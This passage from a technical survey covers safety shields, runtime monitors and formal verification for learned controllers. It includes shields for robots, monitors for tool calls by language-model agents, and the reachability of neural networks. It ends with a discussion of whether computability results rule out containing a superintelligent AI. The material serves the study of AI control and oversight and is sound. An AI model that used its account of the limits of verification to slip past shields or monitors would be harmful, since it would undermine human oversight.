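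Rodríguez and colleagues timed their shields on 13 specifications from a 2019 method by Wu and colleagues, which handles linear arithmetic over the reals. Their shields took 157 microseconds on average to produce an output, compared with 557 for the older method. Asking for the closest permitted value raised the average to 171 microseconds. The Boolean part took about 2 microseconds, going by the units in the paper's table, although the paper's text gives a tenth of that. A controller that acts a hundred times a second has 10,000 microseconds per step, so these shields would be fast enough for it. The comparison measured only running time, not how often each design would interrupt a trained policy.

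### A rule against going back

A robot that only avoids collisions may move back and forth in front of an obstacle forever. Kim and colleagues therefore want a shield that can also stop an agent from returning to places it has just visited. They return to their agent on a line, at position x and moving by a at each step, and divide the line into finitely many regions. For every region r, the rule is

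G(x ∈ r → x ∉ r for the next i steps).

To enforce this rule, the shield needs a formula for where each action leads. The natural one is x = x̄ + ā, where the new position is the previous position plus the previous action. But each position then depends on every earlier action, through a chain that grows with the run. The specification therefore has unbounded lookback, so the realizability check might never end.

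Kim and colleagues avoid lookback by predicting the next region instead of recalling the last position. For every region r, they write

G((x + a) ∈ r → X(x ∈ r)).

(The printed formula has R, the set of all regions, in place of the second r.) Each constraint now concerns a single step, and only the name of a region carries over to the next step. Kim and colleagues use the term "anticipation fragment" for the specifications that can be rewritten this way. The rewritten specification contains no lookback, so its realizability is decidable.

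The method assumes that the designers know the part of the dynamics that matters for safety and that this part is deterministic, so the current position and action fix the next position. The number of regions must be finite because the formula needs a separate part for each one. Kim and colleagues also require a fixed horizon i, because without one, an agent that could never return to a region would eventually run out of regions.

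Even under these assumptions, the rewriting loses information, because it lets the environment choose any next position in the correct region, not just x + a. If the rewritten specification is realizable, then so is the original, because the true position is always one of the environment's choices. But the original can be realizable when the rewritten one is not. Suppose an agent starts at 0.9, can move by at most 0.2 per step, and must change region at every step, where the regions meet at 1. With the true dynamics, it can alternate between 0.9 and 1.1 forever. In the rewritten version, the environment can place it at 1.5 after the first move, and it can't leave the region on the next step.

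The rewriting in Kim and colleagues' Theorem 2, which removes lookback from a specification, does not always preserve realizability. The theorem applies if the current values determine the next values of the relevant environment variables, and its proof also assumes that these variables otherwise occur only in constraints of their own, such as v < 10. A specification that encodes a two-counter machine satisfies both conditions. Each counter follows c = c̄ + ā, the controller chooses a from −1, 0 and 1, and the specification requires the controller to follow the machine's program without ever halting. The program only needs to test whether c is 0, which is a constraint on c alone. If the rewriting always preserved realizability, it could be used to decide whether any such machine runs forever, which is impossible. The rewriting is therefore reliable when it shows that a shield exists, but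 when it shows none, one may still exist because the rewriting can lose information.

### Checking every possible history

In their experiments, Kim and colleagues use a related rule. The shield keeps a queue of the robot's most recent poses (position and direction) and actions. It divides poses and actions into finitely many kinds, and forbids an action if the queue already contains the same kind of action in the same kind of pose.

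The realizability check treats the queue as an input that the environment can set to anything. It tests whether, for every observation and every queue content, some action obeys the rules. If so, the shield is proper and doesn't have to look ahead, because no action can leave the robot without a permitted action later.

If the answer is no, the specification may still be realizable. Suppose five regions lie in a row, numbered 1 to 5, and an agent can move by up to two regions per step. After visiting a region, it must stay out for four steps. The agent can obey this rule forever by repeating the loop 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. It could also visit 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in order without breaking the rule, but it would then be stuck, because the only region it may enter next is 1, which is too far away. A check that lets the environment choose the history finds this case and rejects the rule. Solving the full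 game shows that a proper shield exists and must keep the agent on the loop, in either direction. The same check would reject the rules for the data centre with ten servers, although a proper shield exists for them.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their check may be overly cautious, because a shielded agent may never reach some of the states it considers. Their tests include a case where this may have happened. They ran the shield for 500 episodes in each of nine configurations, without checking realizability first, and counted the episodes in which it found no permitted action:

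| Steps in the queue | 3 kinds of action | 5 kinds of action | 30 kinds of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

In testing, the shield never got stuck with 100 steps and 30 kinds of action, but the check rejects this configuration. A queue of 100 steps is long enough to contain all 30 kinds of action in the same pose, which would leave the robot with no allowed action. Kim and colleagues present this as a danger that testing missed, but the shield might never allow that history to arise. Finding out would require solving the full game. They used a configuration that passed the check for the remaining experiments. They report it as 30 steps and 13 kinds of action, but the table suggests that they swapped the numbers.

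### How the shield affected a robot's performance

The robot in these experiments has to reach a target without a map. It measures the distance to obstacles with 23 laser beams spaced about 15 degrees apart. At each step it turns and then drives. The collision rules forbid a right turn if any beam detects an obstacle closer than a precomputed threshold, and likewise for left turns. They also forbid driving farther than the free distance ahead or behind.

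The robot can always obey the collision rules by standing still, unless it is already touching something. The rule against repetition removes this default, because the robot cannot stay in the same pose indefinitely. Combining the two kinds of rule makes the realizability check necessary.

During training without a shield, the robot reached a success rate of 98.1%, with collisions in 1.2% of episodes. Kim and colleagues then tested five policies in 500 runs each, and the unshielded success rates were lower than in training. In the table, each entry gives the percentage of successful runs, followed by the percentage with a collision:

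| Policy | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both, with closest replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 92 / 0 |
| Expert B | 88 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Moderate A | 77 / 1 | 76 / 0 | 79 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| Moderate B | 85 / 4 | 85 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| Unsafe | 22 / 78 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 1 | 69 / 1 |

The moderate policies come from an earlier stage of training, and the unsafe policy is Expert A without its laser readings. The collision rules prevented all of the unsafe policy's crashes, but in most runs it moved back and forth until time ran out. The rule against repetition helped it escape more often, and choosing the closest permitted turn helped even more. For the other four policies, the rule against repetition added only two or three percentage points, about as much as the results varied between random seeds.

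The few remaining collisions happened because the laser beams can miss an obstacle. Kim and colleagues say more beams would prevent these collisions. The realizability proof guarantees a permitted action for every sensor reading, but the robot can still hit objects that its sensors don't detect.

Kim and colleagues also tried a training method that penalizes collisions, without a shield. The five best of 50 trained policies still collided in 5 to 9% of runs. Kim and colleagues describe this method as a marginal improvement over ordinary training, but the two ordinary experts collided in only 3% of runs.

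In a second environment, four agents had to cross to opposite sides of a map while keeping a minimum distance from each other. The shield raised the success rate from 53–66% to 93–97% and eliminated all violations. The agents had not learned to avoid each other in training, so an ordinary policy would probably gain less from the shield.

Kim and colleagues list real-time operation as an unsolved problem for their shield. They limit the time spent searching for the closest action, and if the search finds nothing in time, the shield uses any permitted action the solver returns.

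### Finding out why no shield exists

When a specification is unrealizable, designers need to know which assumption or rule to change. The bounded search by Rodríguez and colleagues can help them find it, using inputs that the environment either fixes in advance or chooses in response to the controller's outputs.

Only the search with reacting inputs is complete up to k, meaning it finds a forced violation whenever one exists within k steps. The search with fixed inputs can miss one, but any explanation it finds is easier to read. In the earlier example, the environment wins in two steps by reacting, but it can also win in four steps with fixed inputs. An input below 5 requires y to be greater than 9 three steps later, and the input 10 at that step requires y to be less than 10. Which explanation is more useful depends on the designer, who can also search for explanations in between, where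 the environment reacts only at a few chosen steps.

Rodríguez and colleagues implemented two ways to run these searches. One passes the arithmetic formula directly to a solver. The other uses Boolean abstraction first, solves a Boolean formula with quantifiers, and translates the answer back into numbers. They prove that both find explanations of the same length. (The printed version of the Boolean algorithm for reacting environments returns "unreal" when its search finds nothing. That would reject every specification with a working shield, and the answer should be "uncertain", as in the other versions.)

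They tested both on eight industrial benchmarks. Each benchmark had two versions, one where the environment could force a violation within k steps and one where it could not.

| Environment's inputs | Method | Steps | Cases finished (of 16) | Seconds for finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Boolean | 100 | 16 | 8 to 14, plus 3 to 7 for the abstraction |
| Fixed in advance | Arithmetic | 100 | 16 | 11 to 19 |
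| Reacting | Boolean | 10 | 16 | 341 to 5,343 |
| Reacting | Boolean | 20 | 8 | 475 to 6,563 |
| Reacting | Arithmetic | 10 | 11 | 493 to 7,837 |
| Reacting | Arithmetic | 20 | 3 | 681 to 7,029 |

Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that the Boolean method is faster. It is clearly faster when the environment reacts. For fixed inputs over 100 steps, it is barely ahead once the time for the abstraction is included, being faster in nine cases and slower in seven.

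A search over 100 steps is reasonable for industrial specifications. If one rule refers to 0.2 seconds and another to 20 seconds, a step must last 0.2 seconds and the second rule spans 100 steps. With steps of that length, the complete search covers two seconds of operation in all the test cases and four seconds in half of them. It can explain fast failures but would miss a slow one, such as a reserve running out over several minutes.

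### When every action carries some risk

If every available action might cause a failure, no proper shield exists, but designers can still set a limit on the probability of failure. For absolute rules, a single shield can make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this is not always possible when some failures are acceptable. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a five-state system for which no shield can do both.

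Suppose the probability of failure may be at most 50%. A fair coin toss sends the system to state A or state B. In each state, one action is safe and the other is certain to cause a failure. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the states fails half the time, which is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. If the system is in A and the policy proposes the dangerous action, whether the shield should allow it depends on what the policy would have done in B. The history doesn't show this, even if the shield stores all of it, because the system never went to B.

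The designers therefore have to give up one of the two guarantees. For a pessimistic shield, they assume that the policy would have taken the greatest possible risks in the situations that didn't occur. This shield keeps every policy within the limit but blocks some safe ones, and in Heck and colleagues' experiments it permitted the same actions as a shield for absolute safety. For an optimistic shield, they assume the smallest possible risks, so it never changes a safe policy but allows some unsafe ones.

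Heck and colleagues also describe a middle course, which they call a saturated shield. It keeps every policy within the limit, and permitting any additional policy would break that guarantee. In the example, a saturated shield could permit the dangerous action in A and always forbid it in B. Heck and colleagues build towards such shields by adding permissions one at a time, from recorded runs or between episodes, and checking the total risk after each addition.

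Adding permissions during a run would be unsafe. If the coin toss led to A, the shield would permit the dangerous action there because the total risk would still be 50%. It would permit the dangerous action at B for the same reason, so the policy would fail whichever way the coin landed.

Other shields limit the risk of each action separately. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents Tempestpy, a software library that adds shields to standard reinforcement learning programs. For each action, the shield computes the probability of a violation if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, and permits the action if this probability is below a threshold. When every action exceeds the threshold, the shield permits the least risky ones, so the agent can always act, but in these states the threshold no longer limits the risk.

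Even when no action exceeds the threshold, the risk can add up. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and an action has a 5% chance of causing immediate failure but otherwise leads back to a safe state. The shield permits this action every time, so a policy that takes it 15 times has a 54% chance of failing. Heck and colleagues make the same point about an older kind of shield that also judges each action by itself.

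### Repairing the rules while the system runs

A proper shield can also stop being proper if the environment does something the designers had assumed impossible. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing the specification during operation. It uses GR(1), a restricted class of temporal specifications over Boolean variables that separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees by the controller. Synthesis is much faster for GR(1) than for full temporal logic.

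The first example is a pump in a mine. If the water is high, the pump must run at the next step. If there is methane, the pump must be off at the next step, because running it could cause an explosion. The specification is realizable only because it assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they did, no output would satisfy both rules.

When a monitor detects such a violation, the system pauses normal operation and starts repairing its specification. A learning program first weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened, and a synthesis tool checks whether the guarantees are still realizable. If they aren't, the tool produces a strategy by which the environment could defeat the controller, and the learning program uses that strategy to weaken the guarantees. In the mine, the repaired rule requires the pump to run after high water only if there is no methane.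 Georgescu and colleagues prove that the new specification is realizable and that the system can continue from its current state.

The new shield always has a permitted action again, but it guarantees less than the old one. The repair weakens protection against flooding to keep the protection against explosions. That seems sensible, but dropping the methane rule would also have removed the conflict, so realizability alone isn't a reason to prefer this repair.

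In the tests after training, high water and methane sometimes occurred together. A learned policy with the repairing shield satisfied the repaired rules in every test run, and the shield replaced 19% of its actions. With a fixed shield that enforced both original rules and accepted any action when they conflicted, the policy satisfied the repaired rules in none of the runs, and the shield replaced 40% of its actions. The average reward was slightly lower with the repairing shield (−765) than with the fixed one (−747). A fixed controller synthesized from the repaired rules also satisfied them in every run, but its reward was −1,018. Learning therefore still helped after the repair, because the shield let the policy choose among the permitted actions.

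### Rules for the tool calls of a language-model agent

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as programs that read files, send messages or change a database. A rule such as "after reading a confidential file, never send a message outside the company" also depends on earlier actions. To enforce this rule, the shield needs only one bit of memory, which records whether the agent has read such a file.

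If the rules only forbid calls, and the agent may stop at any time, a shield can never get stuck. Conflicts can arise when an earlier call creates an obligation. Suppose an agent must release every database lock within three calls and before it stops. After a failed security check, it must not change the database, and releasing a lock counts as a change. If the agent takes a lock and then runs a check that fails, it can neither release the lock nor stop, and within three calls it will have no permitted action left. A filter that examines only the current call would permit both the lock and the check, because neither breaks a rule.

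These rules involve only a few Boolean facts and a counter up to three, so the backward computation for finitely many states can solve the game. It removes every state where the agent holds a lock and the check has failed. Since the agent can't control the result of a check, the shield must block checks while the agent holds a lock. The agent can still do its work by running the check before taking a lock.

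Numeric rules can require limits on the values they track to keep realizability decidable. For example, if a shield tracks spending in whole cents and allows refunds, the total needs both a lower and an upper limit.

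## Verifying a given controller instead of synthesising one

Many AI controllers already exist when someone asks whether they are safe. An engineer with a trained network wants to know how that network behaves, not whether a better controller is possible. Realizability is one of four questions about a specification, and they differ in difficulty:

| Question | Without lookback | With lookback over linear integer arithmetic |
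|---|---|---|
| Does the trace so far satisfy the specification? | Decidable | Decidable |
| Can some continuation of the trace still satisfy it? | Decidable | Semi-decidable |
| Does this controller satisfy it whatever the environment does? | Undecidable if the controller can store unbounded numbers | Undecidable, even if the controller has no memory |
| Does any controller satisfy it? | Decidable | Not even semi-decidable |

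The first question is easy because every constraint contains only known numbers. A program inserts the values and does the arithmetic. For lookback, it only has to store each variable's previous value. The other three questions are about runs that haven't happened yet.

### Monitors that look ahead

A monitor watches a running system without needing access to its code. After each step, a simple monitor checks whether the trace so far satisfies the specification. An anticipatory monitor also checks whether any continuation could satisfy it, so it can report a failure as soon as none can.

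*Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (Felli, Montali and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for LTLf with linear arithmetic and comparisons across time steps. After each step, the monitor gives one of four verdicts on the specification: currently satisfied, currently violated, permanently satisfied or permanently violated. A verdict is permanent if no continuation of the trace would change whether the specification is satisfied, and current otherwise.

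In one of their examples, x must never fall and must equal 2 at some step:

X_w G(x ≥ x̄) ∧ F(x = 2).

Suppose x takes the values 0, 1, 3 and 4. After 0 and 1 the specification is currently violated, but x could still reach 2. After 3 it is permanently violated. The automaton that treats each constraint as a proposition is in the same state after all four values, so its state doesn't distinguish the two cases. Felli and colleagues therefore compute a formula for each state that describes the values from which an accepting state is still reachable. Here the formula is x ≤ 2.

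No algorithm can compute the correct verdict for every specification with lookback. For any formula φ, Xφ does not yet hold on a trace with one step, because there is no second step. It is currently violated if some continuation satisfies φ, and permanently violated otherwise. A complete monitor would therefore decide whether φ is satisfiable, which is undecidable. Like satisfiability, monitoring is still semi-decidable.

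An anticipatory monitor does not replace a shield, because it checks for a continuation in which the environment cooperates. In the data centre with ten servers, running no servers when demand is 0 lets the environment force a violation. The monitor doesn't warn of this early, because demand and the number of servers could always stay the same.

The absence of an opponent also makes monitoring decidable for some specifications whose realizability is undecidable. Felli and colleagues prove that monitoring is decidable for comparisons of integers by order and equality, the constraints that Bhaskar and Praveen used to prove realizability undecidable. Monitoring is also easier because the monitor has the current values. If x must rise until it exceeds 5, the number of steps this can take depends on the current value of x. An analysis covering every possible starting value would have to distinguish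 infinitely many cases. A monitor needs to analyse only the current case, though it must repeat the analysis for each new combination of values.

Monitoring can also be harder than satisfiability. Satisfiability is decidable for constraints of the form x − y ≥ k, with k a natural number, but Felli and colleagues point out that monitoring them is undecidable. To tell current from permanent satisfaction, a monitor has to check whether a continuation could break the specification, so it also needs the negated constraints x − y < k. Two of these, x − x̄ < 2 and x̄ − x < 0, force x to exceed its previous value x̄ by exactly 1, which is enough to program a counter.

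### Newer monitors

Felli and colleagues' method builds an automaton and then a graph of formulas, which may be infinite. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, avoid both. After each step they use progression to compute what remains of the specification, inserting the actual numbers, and pass the result to a satisfiability solver. If x must rise at every step and equal 2 at some point, a first value of 0 leaves "x > 0 now, x keeps rising, and x equals 2 at some point", which is satisfiable. A first value of 3 leaves the same formula with x > 3, which is not. (The printed progression rule for "release", the operator they use to define "always", swaps its two arguments. As printed, it would turn every "always" formula into false.)

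They collected 36 pairs of an arithmetic formula and a trace from the literature and allowed 180 seconds for each. The progression monitor handled 32 pairs, their own fast version of the automaton method handled 19, and the older tool handled 10. Progression handled every pair that the automaton method did. On those pairs, it took 28% as long as the automaton method on average, because it processes only the given trace, while the automaton method spent over 99% of its time preparing for traces that never occurred.

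With Boolean variables, the automaton method is about twice as fast as progression when it finishes, but it often fails on large formulas. It finished 2,621 of 3,637 tests based on real business processes, while progression finished 3,535. In every test where progression ran out of time but the automaton method did not, the final verdict was permanent. Winkler and colleagues suggest that progression timed out in these cases because the solver had to prove that no suitable continuation exists, which is harder than finding one.

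For a safety property, every violation is permanent, so the monitor can skip one of its two satisfiability checks. It can skip the other check for properties that can never fail once they hold. Only the remaining check then has to stay within a decidable class, which extends monitoring to some of the larger classes that Geatti and colleagues found for satisfiability. For example, a specification may require x < y to hold until a step is followed by one where x + y = 27. The addition is allowed because the sum has to equal 27 only once.

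*Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) adds data such as database records. In its example, an AI agent looks through ticket offers for a concert and must always keep the cheapest one so far. Its owner monitors whether it will end up with a particular €100 ticket. Once the agent has bookmarked a €95 ticket, it can never return to the more expensive one, so the monitor reports a permanent violation. A monitor without anticipation would have to wait until the search ended. Gianola and colleagues prove that monitoring is decidable when the only arithmetic is comparing rational numbers and the records come from a read-only database whose tables don't refer to each other in a cycle.

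### A neural network can run a counter machine

Verifying a given controller can be harder than synthesising one, and can be undecidable even when the specification is trivial. For example, F(p = 4) has no lookback, and a controller can satisfy it by outputting 4 at the first step. But if the given controller outputs the instruction numbers of a two-counter machine, where 4 is the halt instruction, verifying it means deciding whether the machine halts.

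Lookback in the specification is a separate source of difficulty. In the earlier reduction where the environment runs the counter machine, even a controller that always outputs 0 satisfies the specification exactly when the machine halts.

An ordinary feedforward neural network stores nothing between steps, but Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, show that the first problem applies even to such a network if it can read its last output. They consider networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(z, 0) from a weighted sum z. The network controls a physical system, called the "plant", and the question is whether the plant can ever reach a given set of states. In their proof, the plant only returns the network's output as its next input.

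The machine that moves c₁ into c₂ shows how this works. Instruction 1 goes to 4 if c₁ is 0 and to 2 otherwise, instruction 2 subtracts 1 from c₁, and instruction 3 adds 1 to c₂ and returns to 1. For a whole number p, the expression

tᵢ = max(p − i + 1, 0) − 2 · max(p − i, 0) + max(p − i − 1, 0)

is 1 if p = i and 0 otherwise, so it tests whether the machine is at instruction i. Let z = max(t₁ − c₁, 0), which is 1 only if the machine is at instruction 1 and c₁ is 0. The next configuration is then

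p′ = p + t₁ + 2z + t₂ − 2t₃

c₁′ = c₁ − t₂

c₂′ = c₂ + t₃.

A ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute these three numbers. Starting from p = 1, c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 0, it reaches p = 4 after seven steps, as the machine does.

Schilling and Zimmermann build a network for every two-counter machine, which proves that the problem is undecidable even under strong restrictions:

- The plant does nothing except return the network's output.
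- All weights are integers.
- The network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. One hidden layer is enough if the numbers of inputs and outputs may grow with the machine.
- There is a single starting state, and the target is that one output equals a given number.

The width of the layers is not fixed, because it depends on the machine's program.

They also prove that reachability is semi-decidable for a large class of plants, those whose input-output behaviour a finite automaton can check by reading the numbers digit by digit. The class includes plants that switch between finitely many modes, each of which updates the state by a linear formula, as in some models of adaptive cruise control. If the target is a set of dangerous states, a search through more and more steps will eventually detect every controller that can reach it, but no procedure can confirm the safety of every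 safe controller. For sufficiently complex plants, the problem is undecidable even without a controller.

### Checking a fixed number of steps

If a run has at most N steps, the third question becomes decidable for a ReLU network and a plant with linear dynamics. As in the earlier bounded searches, a program copies every variable for each step. It writes each neuron y = max(z, 0) as

(z ≥ 0 ∧ y = z) ∨ (z < 0 ∧ y = 0)

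and asks a solver whether any inputs lead to a violation. The whole formula is linear arithmetic, whatever lookback the specification contains.

Verification can take a long time because each neuron has two cases. A network with 100 ReLUs, unrolled over 50 steps, has 5,000 neurons and up to 2^5000 combinations of cases. Solvers can rule out most of these combinations in groups, but even analysing a single pass through a network is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast.

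Real plants also have nonlinear dynamics. Many tools therefore compute a set that is certain to contain every state the system can be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets contains a dangerous state, the system is safe for that many steps. If one does, the system may still be safe, because the sets can include states that it can't reach.

According to *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), some verification tools lose too much precision, while others translate the network and linear bounds on the plant's behaviour into a single optimisation problem, which becomes too hard for large networks. The paper's program unrolls the network and the plant into one graph for all the steps, which preserves relations between values at different steps, and encloses each nonlinear part between two linear functions. If the resulting bounds are too loose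 to prove safety, the program splits a range of states in two, or treats a neuron's two cases separately, and tries again. It can process many of these smaller problems in parallel on graphics processors.

The annual competition for such tools shows what sizes are typical. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe 12 benchmarks on which four tools competed in 2026. Three of them have these sizes:

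| Benchmark | Network | Time covered | Decisions by the network | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Five layers of 20 neurons | 5 seconds | 50 | Keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes |
| Cart with a rotating weight | Three hidden layers of 20 neurons | 5 seconds | 10 | Reach a target region |
| Unicycle model of a car | One hidden layer of 500 neurons | 10 seconds | 50 | Reach a target region |

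The starting conditions are narrow too. In the cruise control benchmark, the controlled car's speed starts between 30 and 30.2. A successful proof covers every run from the listed conditions for the listed time, but not what happens after that time.

Another benchmark in the competition is an aircraft collision avoidance controller that depends on its own past output. Every second, it gives the pilot one of nine instructions, such as "do not climb". The previous instruction determines which of its nine networks chooses the next one. This kind of lookback does not cause undecidability because the controller only has to remember which of the nine instructions it gave last.

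When the whole system has finitely many states, a tool can analyse a fixed controller exactly. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) did this for a learned policy that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets expire after about five days, and the state consists of the weekday, the pending orders and the stock at each age. With the policy fixed, only demand is uncertain, so the tool needs to build only the states the policy can reach. It calculated a 2.9% probability of running out within 200 steps and a 1.1% probability of filling the store, both exact for Gross's model of demand.

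### Invariants

One can prove that a controller is safe forever by finding an inductive invariant, which is a set of situations that contains the starting one, contains no violation, and cannot be left in one step. The system then stays in the set forever, so the proof has to examine only a single step.

Consider the data centre without a cap on demand or servers, where demand x rises by at most 2 per step. The number of servers y must cover demand and change by at most 2. Suppose the controller starts with y = x and afterwards uses a network with a single ReLU:

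y = ȳ − 2 + max(x − ȳ + 2, 0).

This is the larger of x and ȳ − 2, so the controller removes servers as fast as the rules allow without falling below demand. The invariant is x ≤ y. To check it, a solver looks for values satisfying x̄ ≤ ȳ and x ≤ x̄ + 2 for which the next step breaks a rule or violates the invariant. None exist, because y is at least both x and ȳ − 2, and it is at most ȳ + 2 since x ≤ x̄ + 2 ≤ ȳ + 2. The controller is therefore safe on runs of any length, even though the system has infinitely many states. Unrolling the system for 50 steps would take far more work and would not show that step 51 is safe.

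Checking a proposed invariant is decidable if the network consists of ReLUs and linear arithmetic describes the plant and the invariant, but finding an invariant is harder. If the check fails, the controller may still be safe, because the step that leaves the invariant set may start from a state the system never reaches. Some safe controllers have no invariant that linear arithmetic can express. If every safe controller had one, a program could test every formula as an invariant while also searching for a violation, and one of the two searches would always end. This would decide the reachability problem that Schilling and Zimmermann proved undecidable.

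Engineers can also prove the invariant before they have a network. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, notes that tools that follow a system step by step can't give guarantees for unlimited time, because their approximation errors accumulate. It describes an alternative, VerSAILLE, which starts with a computer-checked proof that a "control envelope", a set of permitted actions in each situation, is safe forever. A network verifier then checks that a given network always outputs an action inside the envelope. Any network that passes is safe for unlimited time, and a new version needs only the second check. A shield that enforced the same envelope would never have to replace such a network's outputs.

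For systems in continuous time, the usual form of invariant is a barrier certificate, a function whose sign separates the states the system can enter from those it can't. Designers often train a second neural network as this function. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) stresses that a learned certificate must itself be proved correct, since training doesn't ensure that it is.

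Recurrent networks have their own memory, and earlier work showed that they can run counter machines without a plant. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) therefore checks safety over a fixed horizon. When the check fails, the method can work backwards from the unsafe states to construct an actual unsafe run.

### Finite precision

Actual computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits, so a controller and its memory have finitely many states. If there are also finitely many possible inputs, all four questions are decidable in principle.

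This seldom helps in practice. Three 32-bit variables have 2^96 combinations of values, or about 8 × 10^28. A computer that examined a billion billion combinations per second would need about 2,500 years, and each additional 32-bit variable would multiply that time by more than four billion. A network's inputs and any stored history add to the count, but its weights don't, because they stay fixed during a run.

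Verifiers therefore usually reason about formulas that cover many values at once, even for systems with finite precision. The proof for the one-neuron controller above takes three inequalities, however large the numbers are. But a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for a program that rounds or overflows, so the program needs either a safety margin or a proof that accounts for the rounding.

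### Do these theorems rule out guarantees for AI?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues argued that computability theory makes strict containment of a superintelligent AI impossible. Containment, they reason, would require a procedure that determines whether running a program will harm humans. But for any program T, one can write another that runs T and then does something harmful. If T itself is harmless, the new program causes harm exactly when T halts. A procedure that always recognised harmful programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

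The proof is correct, but it rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for all programs, and safety doesn't require one. A cautious checker can approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest. It would reject every program that contains the harmful instruction, including those in which T never halts and the instruction never runs. Because the problem is undecidable, such a checker has to reject some harmless programs, but it never has to approve a harmful one. A designer who can choose which program to build may be able to avoid the difficult cases.

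Considering only one program doesn't always remove the difficulty. Some programs can run any program they receive as input, and Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could do this. A fixed ReLU network can also simulate a universal counter machine, in which case no algorithm can decide for every starting state whether the network reaches its target. One can still prove statements that cover all of such a program's inputs at once, for instance that a shield between the program and its actuators lets through only permitted outputs, without predicting what the program will compute.

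Gabriel Melo and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a given standard. This follows from Rice's theorem, by which any property of what programs compute is undecidable if some programs have it and others don't. But they point out that one can build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations that are each proved aligned. They therefore want alignment to follow from a system's architecture instead of from tests on a finished model, and they require that the system always halts.

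The successful methods above, from decidable fragments to control envelopes, build controllers within a class that can be proved correct. However, the proof has to cover how the parts interact. The agent described earlier is permitted to take a database lock and to run a security check, but doing these in the wrong order can leave it with no permitted action.

Alignment is undecidable even for programs that are guaranteed to halt. For any counter machine, one can write a program that takes a number n, runs the machine for n steps, and outputs 1 if the machine has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, and it outputs 1 on some input if and only if the machine eventually halts. Since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary counter machine halts, none can decide for all such programs whether they ever give the forbidden output 1. One can check any single input by running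 the program, but checking all inputs requires either a limit on their size or a proof.

Proofs about particular programs are compatible with undecidability, which only rules out a method that works for every program. For example, *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Gerwin Klein et al., 2009) presents a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its formal specification.

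Such a proof requires an exact specification, like the one for seL4. Alfonseca and colleagues' "harm to humans" has no exact definition, so a verifier cannot yet check even a single program for it.
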